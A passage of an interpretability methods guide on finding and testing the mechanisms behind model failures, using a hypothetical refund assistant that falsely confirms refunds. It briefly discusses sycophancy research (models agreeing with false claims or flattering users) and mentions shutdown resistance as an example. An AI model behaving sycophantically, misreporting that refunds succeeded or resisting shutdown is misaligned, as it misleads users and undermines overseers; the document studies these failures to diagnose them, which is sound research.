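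Choosing the best of ten circuits also makes a coincidental match more likely. If an irrelevant circuit had a 10% chance of matching the model on one prompt, ten such circuits would have a 65% chance of including at least one match. Wu and colleagues make the related point that a circuit can agree with the full model on one prompt but behave very differently on others.

The overlap between circuits suggests that the method finds more than coincidences. For one randomly chosen prompt, 66 connections appeared in every 500-connection circuit, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about eight. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, so a search on that prompt alone would have missed them.

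Wu and Barez also tested 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical gender. Removing the gender-related features in the most faithful circuit reduced the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.011 for the least faithful circuit. The gap was initially 0.542, so even the most faithful circuit led to only a small change in behaviour.

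### Extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts

The quality of a circuit can also seem to vary widely from prompt to prompt. On one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with only 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, while a larger circuit had an unfaithfulness of around 80. They consider this variation largely harmless, because the worst scores tend to occur where the full model behaves almost the same on the clean and contrast prompts. The score is divided by that difference in behaviour, so a small error looks enormous when the difference is near zero.

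Suppose the full model's behaviour is 0.50 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit reproduces 0.45 and 0.03. The unfaithfulness is 0.1 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 1.05. Adding up the behaviour across both prompts before dividing gives a faithfulness of 0.48/0.51, or 0.94, and an unfaithfulness of 0.06. Wu and colleagues recommend this pooled figure. It is more stable, but errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a circuit can fail on prompts with weak behaviour without changing the total much.

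Pooling isn't possible with a single prompt, so Wu and Barez use a score that stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{M(x_1)-M_C(x_1)}{M(x_1)-M(x_0)}\right|,\,1\right)$$

On one exam question, the measure was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the contrast prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The usual faithfulness score was 2.15, while the new score was 0 because the circuit's error was larger than the difference between the two prompts that it was meant to explain. An extreme value of the usual score can be a sign that the contrast barely changes the output, as with the successful refund. The new score doesn't show this, so an investigator should also report $M(x_1)$ and $M(x_0)$.

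### From short templates to a refund chat

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The agreement prompts are often only a few words long, and researchers can judge the answer from the next word. A refund chat may have thousands of words, and the assistant can confirm a refund in many ways. These studies don't establish whether circuits in a large deployed model would vary more or less, although the exam questions suggest that researchers can find small circuits for more natural prompts.

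Templates are still hard to avoid, partly because the gradient methods blend the clean and contrast prompts word by word, so both must be the same length. For the refund assistant, the investigator could make a short template from each of 12 randomly chosen failures, keeping the customer's wording and the tool's message. Each template would get two contrasts, one with a clear error message and one with a patient customer. The investigator would then find a circuit for each pair of template and contrast, compare only circuits that come from the same kind of contrast, and repeat each search on newly drawn prompts.

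Suppose that, with the error-message contrast, 11 of the 12 templates fall into two families and the last resembles none of the others. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 1/12, or 8%, of failures would belong to families the investigator hasn't seen yet, though this estimate is very rough with only 12 templates.

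## Finding out whether one failure has several mechanisms

If the circuits found for the false refunds fell into two families, with a third kind seen only once, the investigator still would not know how many mechanisms there are. The model might process every failing chat in the same way, even though the search picks out different connections each time. Different chats might fail through different mechanisms, such as A, B and C, which is called mechanistic heterogeneity. Or several mechanisms might contribute to a single reply, for example if the model misreads a vague tool error only when the customer is also insistent.

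The right repair depends on how many mechanisms cause the failure and whether they act together. A single mechanism needs only one repair, even if its circuits look varied, while separate mechanisms need one each. If several mechanisms act together, repairing one might stop the failure completely or have no effect.

### How an average hides two groups

Suppose an intervention stops 90% of the false confirmations in one group of chats and none in another group of the same size. It stops 45% overall, the same average as an intervention that works 45% of the time on every chat. The investigator should treat the two results very differently, because the first intervention nearly eliminates the failure in one group and does nothing for the other.

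Testing an intervention once on each chat can't show whether it works equally well on all of them or only on some. If it has a 45% chance of working on each of 100 chats that always fail without it, a single run of each will show about 45 successes and 55 failures, which is easily mistaken for two kinds of chat. Running each chat 20 times separates the two possibilities. If the effect is uniform, nearly all the chats would succeed in 5 to 13 of their runs. If there are two kinds of chat, half would succeed in about 18 runs and the other half in none.

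The average effect of steering can hide differences between examples in the same way. In an informal experiment with test questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the researcher steered the model harder along a chosen direction. But individual examples responded very differently from one another, and a significant fraction moved the opposite way.

Unequal effects don't prove that there are separate mechanisms, because some chats may be closer to a tipping point. In the simple model used earlier for shutdown resistance, lowering the total by 2 reduces a failure rate of 50% to 12%, but a rate of 98% only to 87%. The same change to the same mechanism therefore removes about three quarters of the failures in one chat and a ninth in the other.

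An investigator who looks for what distinguishes the chats that respond can also find a false answer. If they check 20 irrelevant attributes, such as the day of the week or the customer's browser, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to matter at the usual 5% significance level. Any division into groups therefore needs to be tested on chats that were not used to find it.

### Splitting sycophancy into separate behaviours

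Researchers often study sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with or flattery of its users, as one behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether it has one internal cause. They compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. A model shows sycophantic agreement if, for example, it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, even though it gives the right answer to a neutral question.

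The two kinds of agreement can look identical in a transcript, so one overactive "agree" feature could plausibly produce both. To check, the researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual questions. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction by subtracting the model's average activity without the behaviour from its average activity with it:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{present}}-\bar h_{\text{absent}}$$

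In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

Directions can differ without having separate effects, so the researchers also steered along each one and measured all three behaviours on new examples. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for two of the three models they steered:

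| Model | Steering direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The behaviours separate well in Qwen3-30B but less well in Llama. Steering Llama towards praise changed another behaviour by 7.9 points, a larger change than steering towards sycophantic agreement produced in sycophantic agreement. The effect on praise was still five times as large as this side effect.

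The evidence from more natural conversations is mixed. On a benchmark where users repeatedly press a false belief, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, with increases of 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

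It is also unclear how separate the mechanisms are. Sycophantic agreement always endorses a false statement, while genuine agreement endorses a true one, so the difference between their directions could partly reflect whether the model recognises the statement as false. The two directions are nearly identical in the early layers, which would fit a shared process for agreeing combined with a signal about truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the connection with honesty open. Their results are still good evidence that reducing praise need not reduce agreement with false claims.

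Other researchers have steered sycophancy successfully with a single direction, but this is weak evidence that it has a single mechanism. Suppose half of the examples used to calculate a direction show sycophantic agreement and half show praise. The result would be the average of the directions for the two behaviours. If those two directions are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so steering along it would change both behaviours.

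An investigator who wants to separate two mechanisms needs to intervene on them as well as detect the behaviour inside the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers could detect sycophancy from a model's activity, but steering with the direction they found had limited success.

### Splitting hallucination by what the model knows

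A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or despite having learned it. To separate these cases, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked each question six times, once taking the most probable words and five times sampling at random. If the model never gave the right answer, they attributed its error to ignorance. If it was right all six times, they assumed it knew the answer, then changed the prompt to see whether it would make a mistake.

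The changes ranged from a request for factual answers to three wrong answers placed before the question. Across three models and two sets of trivia questions, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions whose answers they knew. Even the request for factual answers led to errors on 4% to 12% of these questions.

Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite having the needed knowledge, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those they made because they lacked it. The gap was largest for Mistral-7B when wrong answers came before the question, at 51.0% and 2.8%. At those rates, the instruction would correct about 27% of the errors in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds. If nine in ten errors came from missing knowledge, it would correct about 8%, and an investigator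 might discard it even though it corrects half of the other errors.

This result follows partly from how Simhi and colleagues chose the questions. The model had already answered the known questions correctly with another prompt, so it isn't surprising that changing the prompt again often restored the right answer. The researchers also left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, which makes the two groups look more distinct than they would in real use. The distinction is still useful in practice, because fixing errors from missing knowledge requires an outside source of information, while fixing errors on known questions may not.

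The evidence for different internal states is weaker. Simple classifiers used the models' activity to sort answers into three groups: correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. They were right 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained wrong answers and about 50% of the time with the other prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. So the models' activity contains some information about the kind of error, but this doesn't show that each kind has its own mechanism.

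The groups also differ between models. Among questions that two models both knew, the overlap between those they got wrong was only 0.1 to 0.36, so an investigator has to sort the failures again for each model.

Kim (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tests knowledge more generously, counting a model as knowing an answer if any prompt with the same meaning produces it. Kim audited recent papers and found that most of them don't separate errors where some prompt works from errors where none does. The test's result depends on how many prompts the investigator tries. If 5% of rewordings would produce the right answer, an investigator who tries ten has a 60% chance of missing it and wrongly concluding that the knowledge is absent or inaccessible.

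*HACK* (2025) sorts these errors by the model's certainty as well as its knowledge, which may be useful because a model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it has the relevant information. A repair that checks answers only when the model seems unsure would miss those errors.

### Several mechanisms acting in one case

All of these divisions put each failure in one group, but a single reply can have several causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt. It found that multiple mechanisms can produce the behaviour and that they may compete, overlap or back each other up. The model's attention heads also contributed differently to the first repetitions than to later cycles, so the mechanism that starts a loop may not be the one that maintains it.

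To detect such combinations, the investigator can apply two repairs to the same chat, first separately and then together. These are invented failure rates for chats that fail 40% of the time without any repair:

| What causes the failures | Repair A | Repair C | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| A and C, both needed | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A or C, either enough | 39% | 38% | 2% |
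| A in half of the chats, C in the other half | 21% | 21% | 2% |

If either of two mechanisms is enough to cause the failure, repairing one at a time would not stop it, so both would seem irrelevant. Other parts of a model can also make up for a disabled component when the prompt contains only one cause. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites research in which disabling important attention heads led backup heads to contribute more. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the ablated component played no role.

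The last row of the table describes a set of chats, while the other rows could describe a single chat. Two mechanisms that each contribute part of the failure in every chat could also give averages of 21%, 21% and 2%. Running individual chats repeatedly would distinguish this case from a mixed set, in which each repair brings some chats down to 2% and leaves the others at 40%.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

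Failures that look alike can have different mechanisms. Finding different circuits isn't enough to show that they do, because circuits that look different can have the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested for this possibility with a copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The copying rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

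The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appeared in the training data and added a fifth condition that sampled words by their natural frequency. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three sets of prompts and found a circuit from each, giving 75 circuits.

The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In models above 70M parameters, circuits for rare words were larger. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. However, the differences in overlap were small, about as large as the variation between repeated searches. In the largest model, average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in a band appeared in all three of its circuits.

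To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. They measured how much this improved accuracy on that condition and on the others, then calculated

$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on its own condition}}$$

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the added connections help about as much on the other conditions as on the one where the search found them, and a value near 0 means that they help only on that one. In the largest model, the connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model.

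In the four models above 70M parameters, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections common to all five recovered only 14% to 71%, possibly because the model has several usable routes for the same information and each search keeps some and drops others. An investigator who kept only the connections found in all five conditions would lose much of the mechanism.

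The researchers also swapped activity between prompts with common and rare words. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time, and swaps between frequency bands worked almost exactly as well as swaps within one. These results don't rule out separate mechanisms for common and rare words, because the swaps worked best at late layers, where the model has probably already worked out most of its answer. Two different ways of finding the answer could lead to the same internal state by that point.

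### Whether the test could have found a difference

High transfer between bands would mean little if the test always gave that result, so the researchers trained ten small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components.

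In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so components specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is a convincing check that the method can detect completely separate mechanisms. It is less informative about partial separation, because the researchers designed the task to have two distinct routes and kept only the models in which they had confirmed both.

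In the test of word frequency, circuits had a small advantage on their own frequency band in every model, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. This estimate treats the measurements as independent, although they come from only three draws.

The researchers argue that this advantage comes from how they disabled connections, because it disappeared when they set the disabled activity to zero. But the three largest models barely worked with that activity set to zero, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. When the researchers used average activity instead, the advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, though none of the results was statistically significant. The evidence is strongly against a separate mechanism for each band, but the bands may still differ modestly.

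In the largest model, circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones (92.1% accuracy) than from more common words to rarer ones (71.7%). The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. That seems likely, because on a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger and the pattern reversed in four of five models. Transfer efficiency on that task was 94% to 99%.

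All the evidence comes from two simple tasks and one family of small models. The method also doesn't distinguish between uses of the same connection at different positions in the text, and it doesn't analyze features inside a component. Mechanisms could therefore differ at those finer levels even when circuits transfer well.

### Reconciling this with circuits that vary by template

These results seem to conflict with the finding that different templates produce different circuits. Franco and colleagues found this with the two orders of the names, and Wu and colleagues found it with the two groups of agreement templates.

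However, the studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change the copying rule, while changing a template can change what the model has to compute, for example by moving the noun further from its verb. The differences between frequency bands were about as large as the noise from repeated searches, whereas the agreement templates had far less overlap between groups than within them. It is possible that templates change the mechanism and word frequency does not.

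Low overlap can't establish this, though, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one prompt family work on another. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the known circuit for the names task on changed prompt formats. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the model reused all the circuit's components and only added connections at the input. This suggests that at least some format changes extend a mechanism without replacing it.

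Testing whether circuits transfer between template groups would help reconcile the findings. The researchers would search for a circuit several times within each group, then run each circuit on new prompts from its own group and from the others. If the circuits worked about as well on the other groups as on their own, they would probably be different parts of one mechanism. If transfer failed as clearly as it did between the copying rule and the memorised table, the researchers would have good evidence for separate mechanisms.

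When testing each circuit, the researchers would also need to keep only the connections in it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, a much more lenient test that could make circuits appear to transfer when they don't. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Even when transfer succeeds, the signals that the components exchange might differ between prompts. Franco and colleagues found that the same attention head could play the same general role in different templates while carrying different signals. Swapping the signals between prompts, at the layers where the circuits differ, would test for this.

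### A transfer test for the refund failures

For the refund assistant, the investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Draw failures at random and analyse each chat singly. Run it 20 times unchanged and 20 times with each of several edits, such as a clearer tool error, a deleted phrase or a more patient customer. Record how each edit changes the failure rate, along with any circuit or feature scores.
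2. Group chats that respond in similar ways. Clustering software will produce groups even when there are no real divisions, so treat them as guesses.
3. Use half of the chats in each group to design an intervention that stops the failure.
4. Apply every intervention to the other half of every group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random halves to measure the noise.
6. Apply an equally strong intervention in a random direction, to see how often any disturbance stops the failure.

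Suppose the investigator finds three groups, which match mechanisms A, B and C. The intervention for A replaces the activity of the components that read the tool's reply with their activity from a chat with a clear error. For B, it switches off the attention heads that copy the earlier phrase. For C, it removes a feature that responds to pressure from the customer. This table gives the share of false confirmations that each intervention stops:

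| Intervention | Chats in group A | Chats in group B | Chats in group C | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed on A | 88% | 5% | 40% | 52% |
| Designed on B | 6% | 85% | 4% | 33% |
| Designed on C | 8% | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| Random direction | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% |

The last column weights the groups by their shares of the failures, which are 50%, 35% and 15%. An investigator who saw only that column might say that the intervention for A partly fixes every false refund, although it does almost nothing for B.

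Repeating the procedure might give 84% to 91% for A on its own group, 80% to 89% for B and 70% to 86% for C. Most results between groups are then far below those within groups and close to those for a random direction, which is good evidence for separate mechanisms. If all three groups shared a mechanism, all nine results would be about as high as those within groups. If repeats within a group ranged from 10% to 90%, low results between groups would show only that the interventions were unreliable.

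The exception is the intervention for A, which stops 40% of the failures in group C. With 30 test chats in that group, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. (Finding 60 such chats, half for designing an intervention and half for testing it, would require sampling about 400 failures at random.) The investigator therefore looks at the 30 test chats one by one and finds that the intervention for A nearly always works on 12 of them and hardly ever on the other 18.

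The intervention for C also works on those 12 chats. They contain both a vague tool error and an insistent customer, and the failure occurs only when both are present, so either intervention stops it. The other 18 involve only an insistent customer. Group C therefore mixes chats with one mechanism and chats with two acting together.

A very blunt intervention, such as one that prevents the assistant from ever saying "confirmed", could stop the failure in every group and make the three mechanisms look like one in the table. The investigator should therefore also test each intervention on chats where the company really did issue the refund, and reject any that stops the assistant from saying so.

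The table also helps the company decide what to repair first. The intervention for C would prevent about 55% of the complaints but only 17% of the failures. If the interventions for A and B don't interfere with each other, using both would prevent about 56% of the complaints and 80% of the failures.

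## Testing the explanation on failures not used to find it

The investigator read group C's 30 test chats one at a time and discovered that some chats in the group had two causes. Reading them was sensible, but the investigator then built the new explanation to fit those chats, so they can no longer be used to test it. A proper test needs failures that were not used in the search.

### Why success on the first cases proves little

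An explanation nearly always works on the prompts used to find it, since the investigator would otherwise have dropped it. Suppose the investigator tries switching off each of 20 features, one at a time, in five failing chats. None of the features causes the failure, but switching off any of them disrupts the model enough to stop the failure in half of all chats. There is a 47% chance that switching off at least one of the features stops the failure in all five chats. The chance that switching off that feature would also stop the failure in ten new chats is only about 0.1%.

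Chats chosen because they failed once tend to do better when rerun, even if nothing has changed. If they fail in 40% of runs, a useless intervention tried once on each will seem to fix about 60% of them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against treating a single reply as typical of a prompt, so this test needs repeated runs with and without the intervention.

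The test also needs real failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checked whether existing circuits account for the errors that models naturally make. The hand-built circuits, and those found by most of the automated methods, accounted for these errors poorly and often preserved only most of the correct behaviour. A circuit that explains how the assistant correctly reads a tool's reply may therefore not explain its misreadings.

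### Fixing the test in advance

For the refund assistant, the test could work like this:

1. Before the analysis, draw the test failures at random from the logs and set them aside. Keep all chats from one customer, and all rewordings of one failure, on the same side of the split.
2. When the explanation is ready, write down the intervention, its strength and the predicted result.
3. Define a fix. For example, a chat might have to fail in at least 5 of 20 runs without the intervention and at most 1 of 20 with it. Decide how to count chats that rarely fail again.
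4. Set a limit on the damage to chats that went well.
5. Run the intervention, a random one of equal strength and no intervention at all, on both the failures and a set of matched successes.
6. Report the result, whatever it is. If the investigator then adjusts the intervention, the next test needs new failures.

The successes should also match the failures on tool errors, because the aim here is to find damage where it is most likely, not to identify causes.

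*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) uses a similar design for AI agents. It changes one intervention at a time on the same tasks and freezes each failure's label before anyone looks at the matched outcomes. Otherwise, someone who sees that the repair for A did not work on a chat could easily decide that the chat was never a case of A.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for auditing claims about circuits. The checks include held-out data and comparison with null baselines, and missing or unclear evidence counts as a failed check.

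### Counting damage as well as repairs

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, show how much a single success figure can hide. They studied how models decide whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. A detector looked for signs of particular mistakes in a model's internal activity, and they steered the model only when it fired. These are the results for Phi-3.5-mini on test cases:

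| Decision before steering | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Became right | 107 |
| Wrong | Became a different mistake | 46 |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47 |
| Right | Stayed right | 41 |
| Right | Became wrong | 52 |

Steering fixed 107 wrong decisions and ruined 52 right ones, a net gain of 55, but those 52 were more than half of the right decisions it was applied to. It also turned 46 mistakes into other mistakes, which would count as successes if we only counted stopped failures. A refund repair could also replace one mistake with another, for instance by making the assistant tell customers that a pending refund has failed.

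For three other models, Li and Li fixed the intervention and the criteria before opening the test set. One criterion was that more than half of the mistakes that steering changed had to become right decisions, with the whole confidence interval above 50%. Qwen3-8B passed with 73% (interval 60% to 85%). Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B had 58% and 63%, but their intervals included 50%, so Li and Li did not claim a repair for either model.

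Even the successful result provides little evidence about how often steering breaks right decisions. It broke none of Qwen3-8B's, but the detector had fired on only six of them, and zero broken out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

Whether an intervention does more good than harm also depends on how common failures are. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), an intervention on medical answers fully repaired 12.58% of erroneous answers and made 1.84% of safe answers worse. At those rates, it would worsen more answers than it fully repaired if fewer than about 13% were erroneous to begin with.

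False refunds are much rarer, at 0.2% of conversations. In a million conversations, the combined repair for A and B would prevent about 1,600 of the 2,000 failures, but damaging 1% of the 998,000 successes would create 9,980 new failures. The repair prevents more failures than it causes only if the damage rate is below 0.16%. If the investigator tests 60 successes and finds no damage, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. Showing that it is below 0.16% would take about 1,870 randomly chosen successes with no damage. Matched successes are better for finding damage, but they can't be used to estimate its rate across all traffic.

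### What ten successes out of ten show

Suppose the intervention fixes all ten held-out failures in a random sample. If the mechanism accounts for a share $c$ of all failures, and the intervention fixes only those, the chance of this result is $c^{10}$. That is 5% when $c$ is 0.74. So at 95% confidence, the result shows only that the mechanism covers at least 74% of the failures in the population sampled. For $n$ successes out of $n$, the lower bound is

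$$c_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Held-out failures, all fixed | Lowest coverage compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval for ten out of ten would start at 69%.

If the intervention fixes 58 of 59 failures, the bound falls to 92%. With one miss, it would have to fix 92 of 93 to bring the bound back to 95%.

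The bound for 59 agrees with the $3/n$ rule used earlier for clean samples of logs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have seen no complications.

The bound applies only to the population the investigator sampled. Ten complaints would support a claim only about complaints, where mechanism C is heavily over-represented.

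The result is also evidence about the intervention, and the investigator's explanation of why the intervention works could still be wrong. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers often report good validation scores instead of stating the assumptions that a causal claim needs. It cites work showing that patching a direction can change a behaviour that doesn't normally depend on that direction. Blocking the word "confirmed" would also fix all 59 failures without explaining any of them.

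### Sixty prompts from five failures

Paraphrases of a held-out failure add little evidence, because an intervention that works on one version of a chat will probably work on the others. Five held-out failures with 12 paraphrases each would therefore not meet the requirement of 59, even if the intervention worked on all 60 prompts.

Suppose the results within a family of paraphrases have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula used earlier for repeat users, the effective number of cases is

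$$\frac{60}{1+(12-1)\times 0.8}=\frac{60}{9.8}\approx 6.1$$

With about six cases, the lower bound on coverage is 61%, not 95%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) cautions that putting an effective sample size into such a formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 68%, which is also far below 95%.

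The correlation is a guess here, because when all 60 prompts succeed, the results don't vary and can't be used to estimate it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a standard error that allows for clusters of related questions, but its formula adds up deviations from the average score. With 60 successes, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is too.

Such methods need many clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated clustered questions, and only those from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

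With five failures, the investigator can count each one once and report five out of five, which gives a lower bound of 55%. The paraphrases are still useful for checking that the intervention works when the prompts are reworded.

Repeated runs of one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, and that the model answered each prompt five times. These figures are enough to estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful behaviour, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of replies that are harmful is closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

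### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued for decades about this mistake, which Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from a 1964 paper by Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better with the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results may be repeatable with the same words and new people, because the nouns chosen in the first experiment really are easier than the verbs, and the reverse is true in the second. But neither result shows that people are better with nouns or with verbs in general.

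Both experimenters treated the people as a sample but the words as the whole language. They treated the words as a *fixed effect* when they were a *random effect*, something that varies across the population of interest. More participants would not have helped, just as thousands more runs on the same five refund chats would not show how the intervention works on a sixth.

Clark's remedy was to treat the words as a sample too. Researchers usually calculated one test statistic, $F_1$, that allowed for differences between people, and sometimes another, $F_2$, that allowed for differences between words. Clark proposed combining them:

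$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are both 6 and the cut-off for significance is about 4, each test is significant on its own. The combined value is 3, which is below the cut-off, so the experiment doesn't support a claim about new people and new words together.

In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests that ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. They also found that Clark's test was very conservative when items differed little, so it could miss real effects.

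*The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post, points out that ignoring the variation between items isn't always wrong. If a fault had affected only five chats and could never affect another, those five would be the whole population of failures.

### A model with failures as a sample

Researchers now usually handle this with a *mixed-effects model*, which combines fixed and random effects. For the refund test, it could be

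$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_i+v_ix_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that run $j$ of chat $i$ repeats the failure, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The average effect of the intervention is $\beta_1$. The term $u_i$ allows some chats to fail more often than others, and $v_i$ allows them to respond differently to the intervention. The model treats both as random draws, usually from normal distributions centred on zero.

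Comparing each chat with and without the intervention cancels out $u_i$, but not $v_i$. Suppose $\beta_1$ is −4, a large average benefit. If $v_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, nearly every chat benefits. If the standard deviation is 4, the intervention does nothing or makes things worse in 16% of chats. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises that a term like $v_i$ may be needed when the same item appears in more than one condition.

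Five chats are too few to estimate that spread well. The normal distribution may also fit poorly if there are separate mechanisms, because the responses would then form distinct groups. The investigator should therefore report each chat's result alongside the model's average.

### How the fallacy affects tests of language models

Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. Over 500 random lists, it was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list. When the question came after, it was right 76.2% of the time. With the question first, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

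The usual margin of error for the first result, about 4 percentage points, covers only the choice of lists, because the calculation treats the prompt's wording and the words in the lists as fixed. Reporting that GPT-4 counts 20-item lists correctly 44% to 53% of the time would therefore be the mistake Clark described.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez applied Clark's remedy to a well-known claim about reasoning. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, took 100 school maths problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Models did worse on the variants, and its authors concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used the model

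$$\text{Correct}\sim\text{Variant}+(1\mid\text{Id})$$

The last term gives each original problem its own difficulty, like $u_i$ above. They measured uncertainty by resampling whole problems along with their variants. Only 8 of the 20 models they retested showed a significant change.

This weakens the general claim, although the other 12 models may still have been affected, since a test based on 100 problems can miss a modest drop. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this made the effect non-significant in four of the eight remaining models.

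### When a few cases are enough

One well-tested failure can show that a mechanism is possible. If the assistant repeatedly misreads a tool error in one chat, and correcting its internal reading of the error stops the false confirmation, then mechanism A can occur. This holds even though the chat came from a biased set of complaints.

One case can also refute a universal claim. If the company says that every false confirmation begins with a tool error, a single false confirmation without a tool error disproves the claim. The investigator should first check the payment record and rerun the chat, because the counterexample is invalid if the chat was graded incorrectly. If the evidence is that an intervention didn't work, the investigator also needs to check that the intervention changed the model's activity as intended.

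Claims about how common a mechanism is need much more evidence than a few chosen cases can provide. A random sample can give a percentage with a known margin of error. The blog post *Estimating universals, averages and percentages* says that a percentage requires looking at every member of the group, which is too strict.

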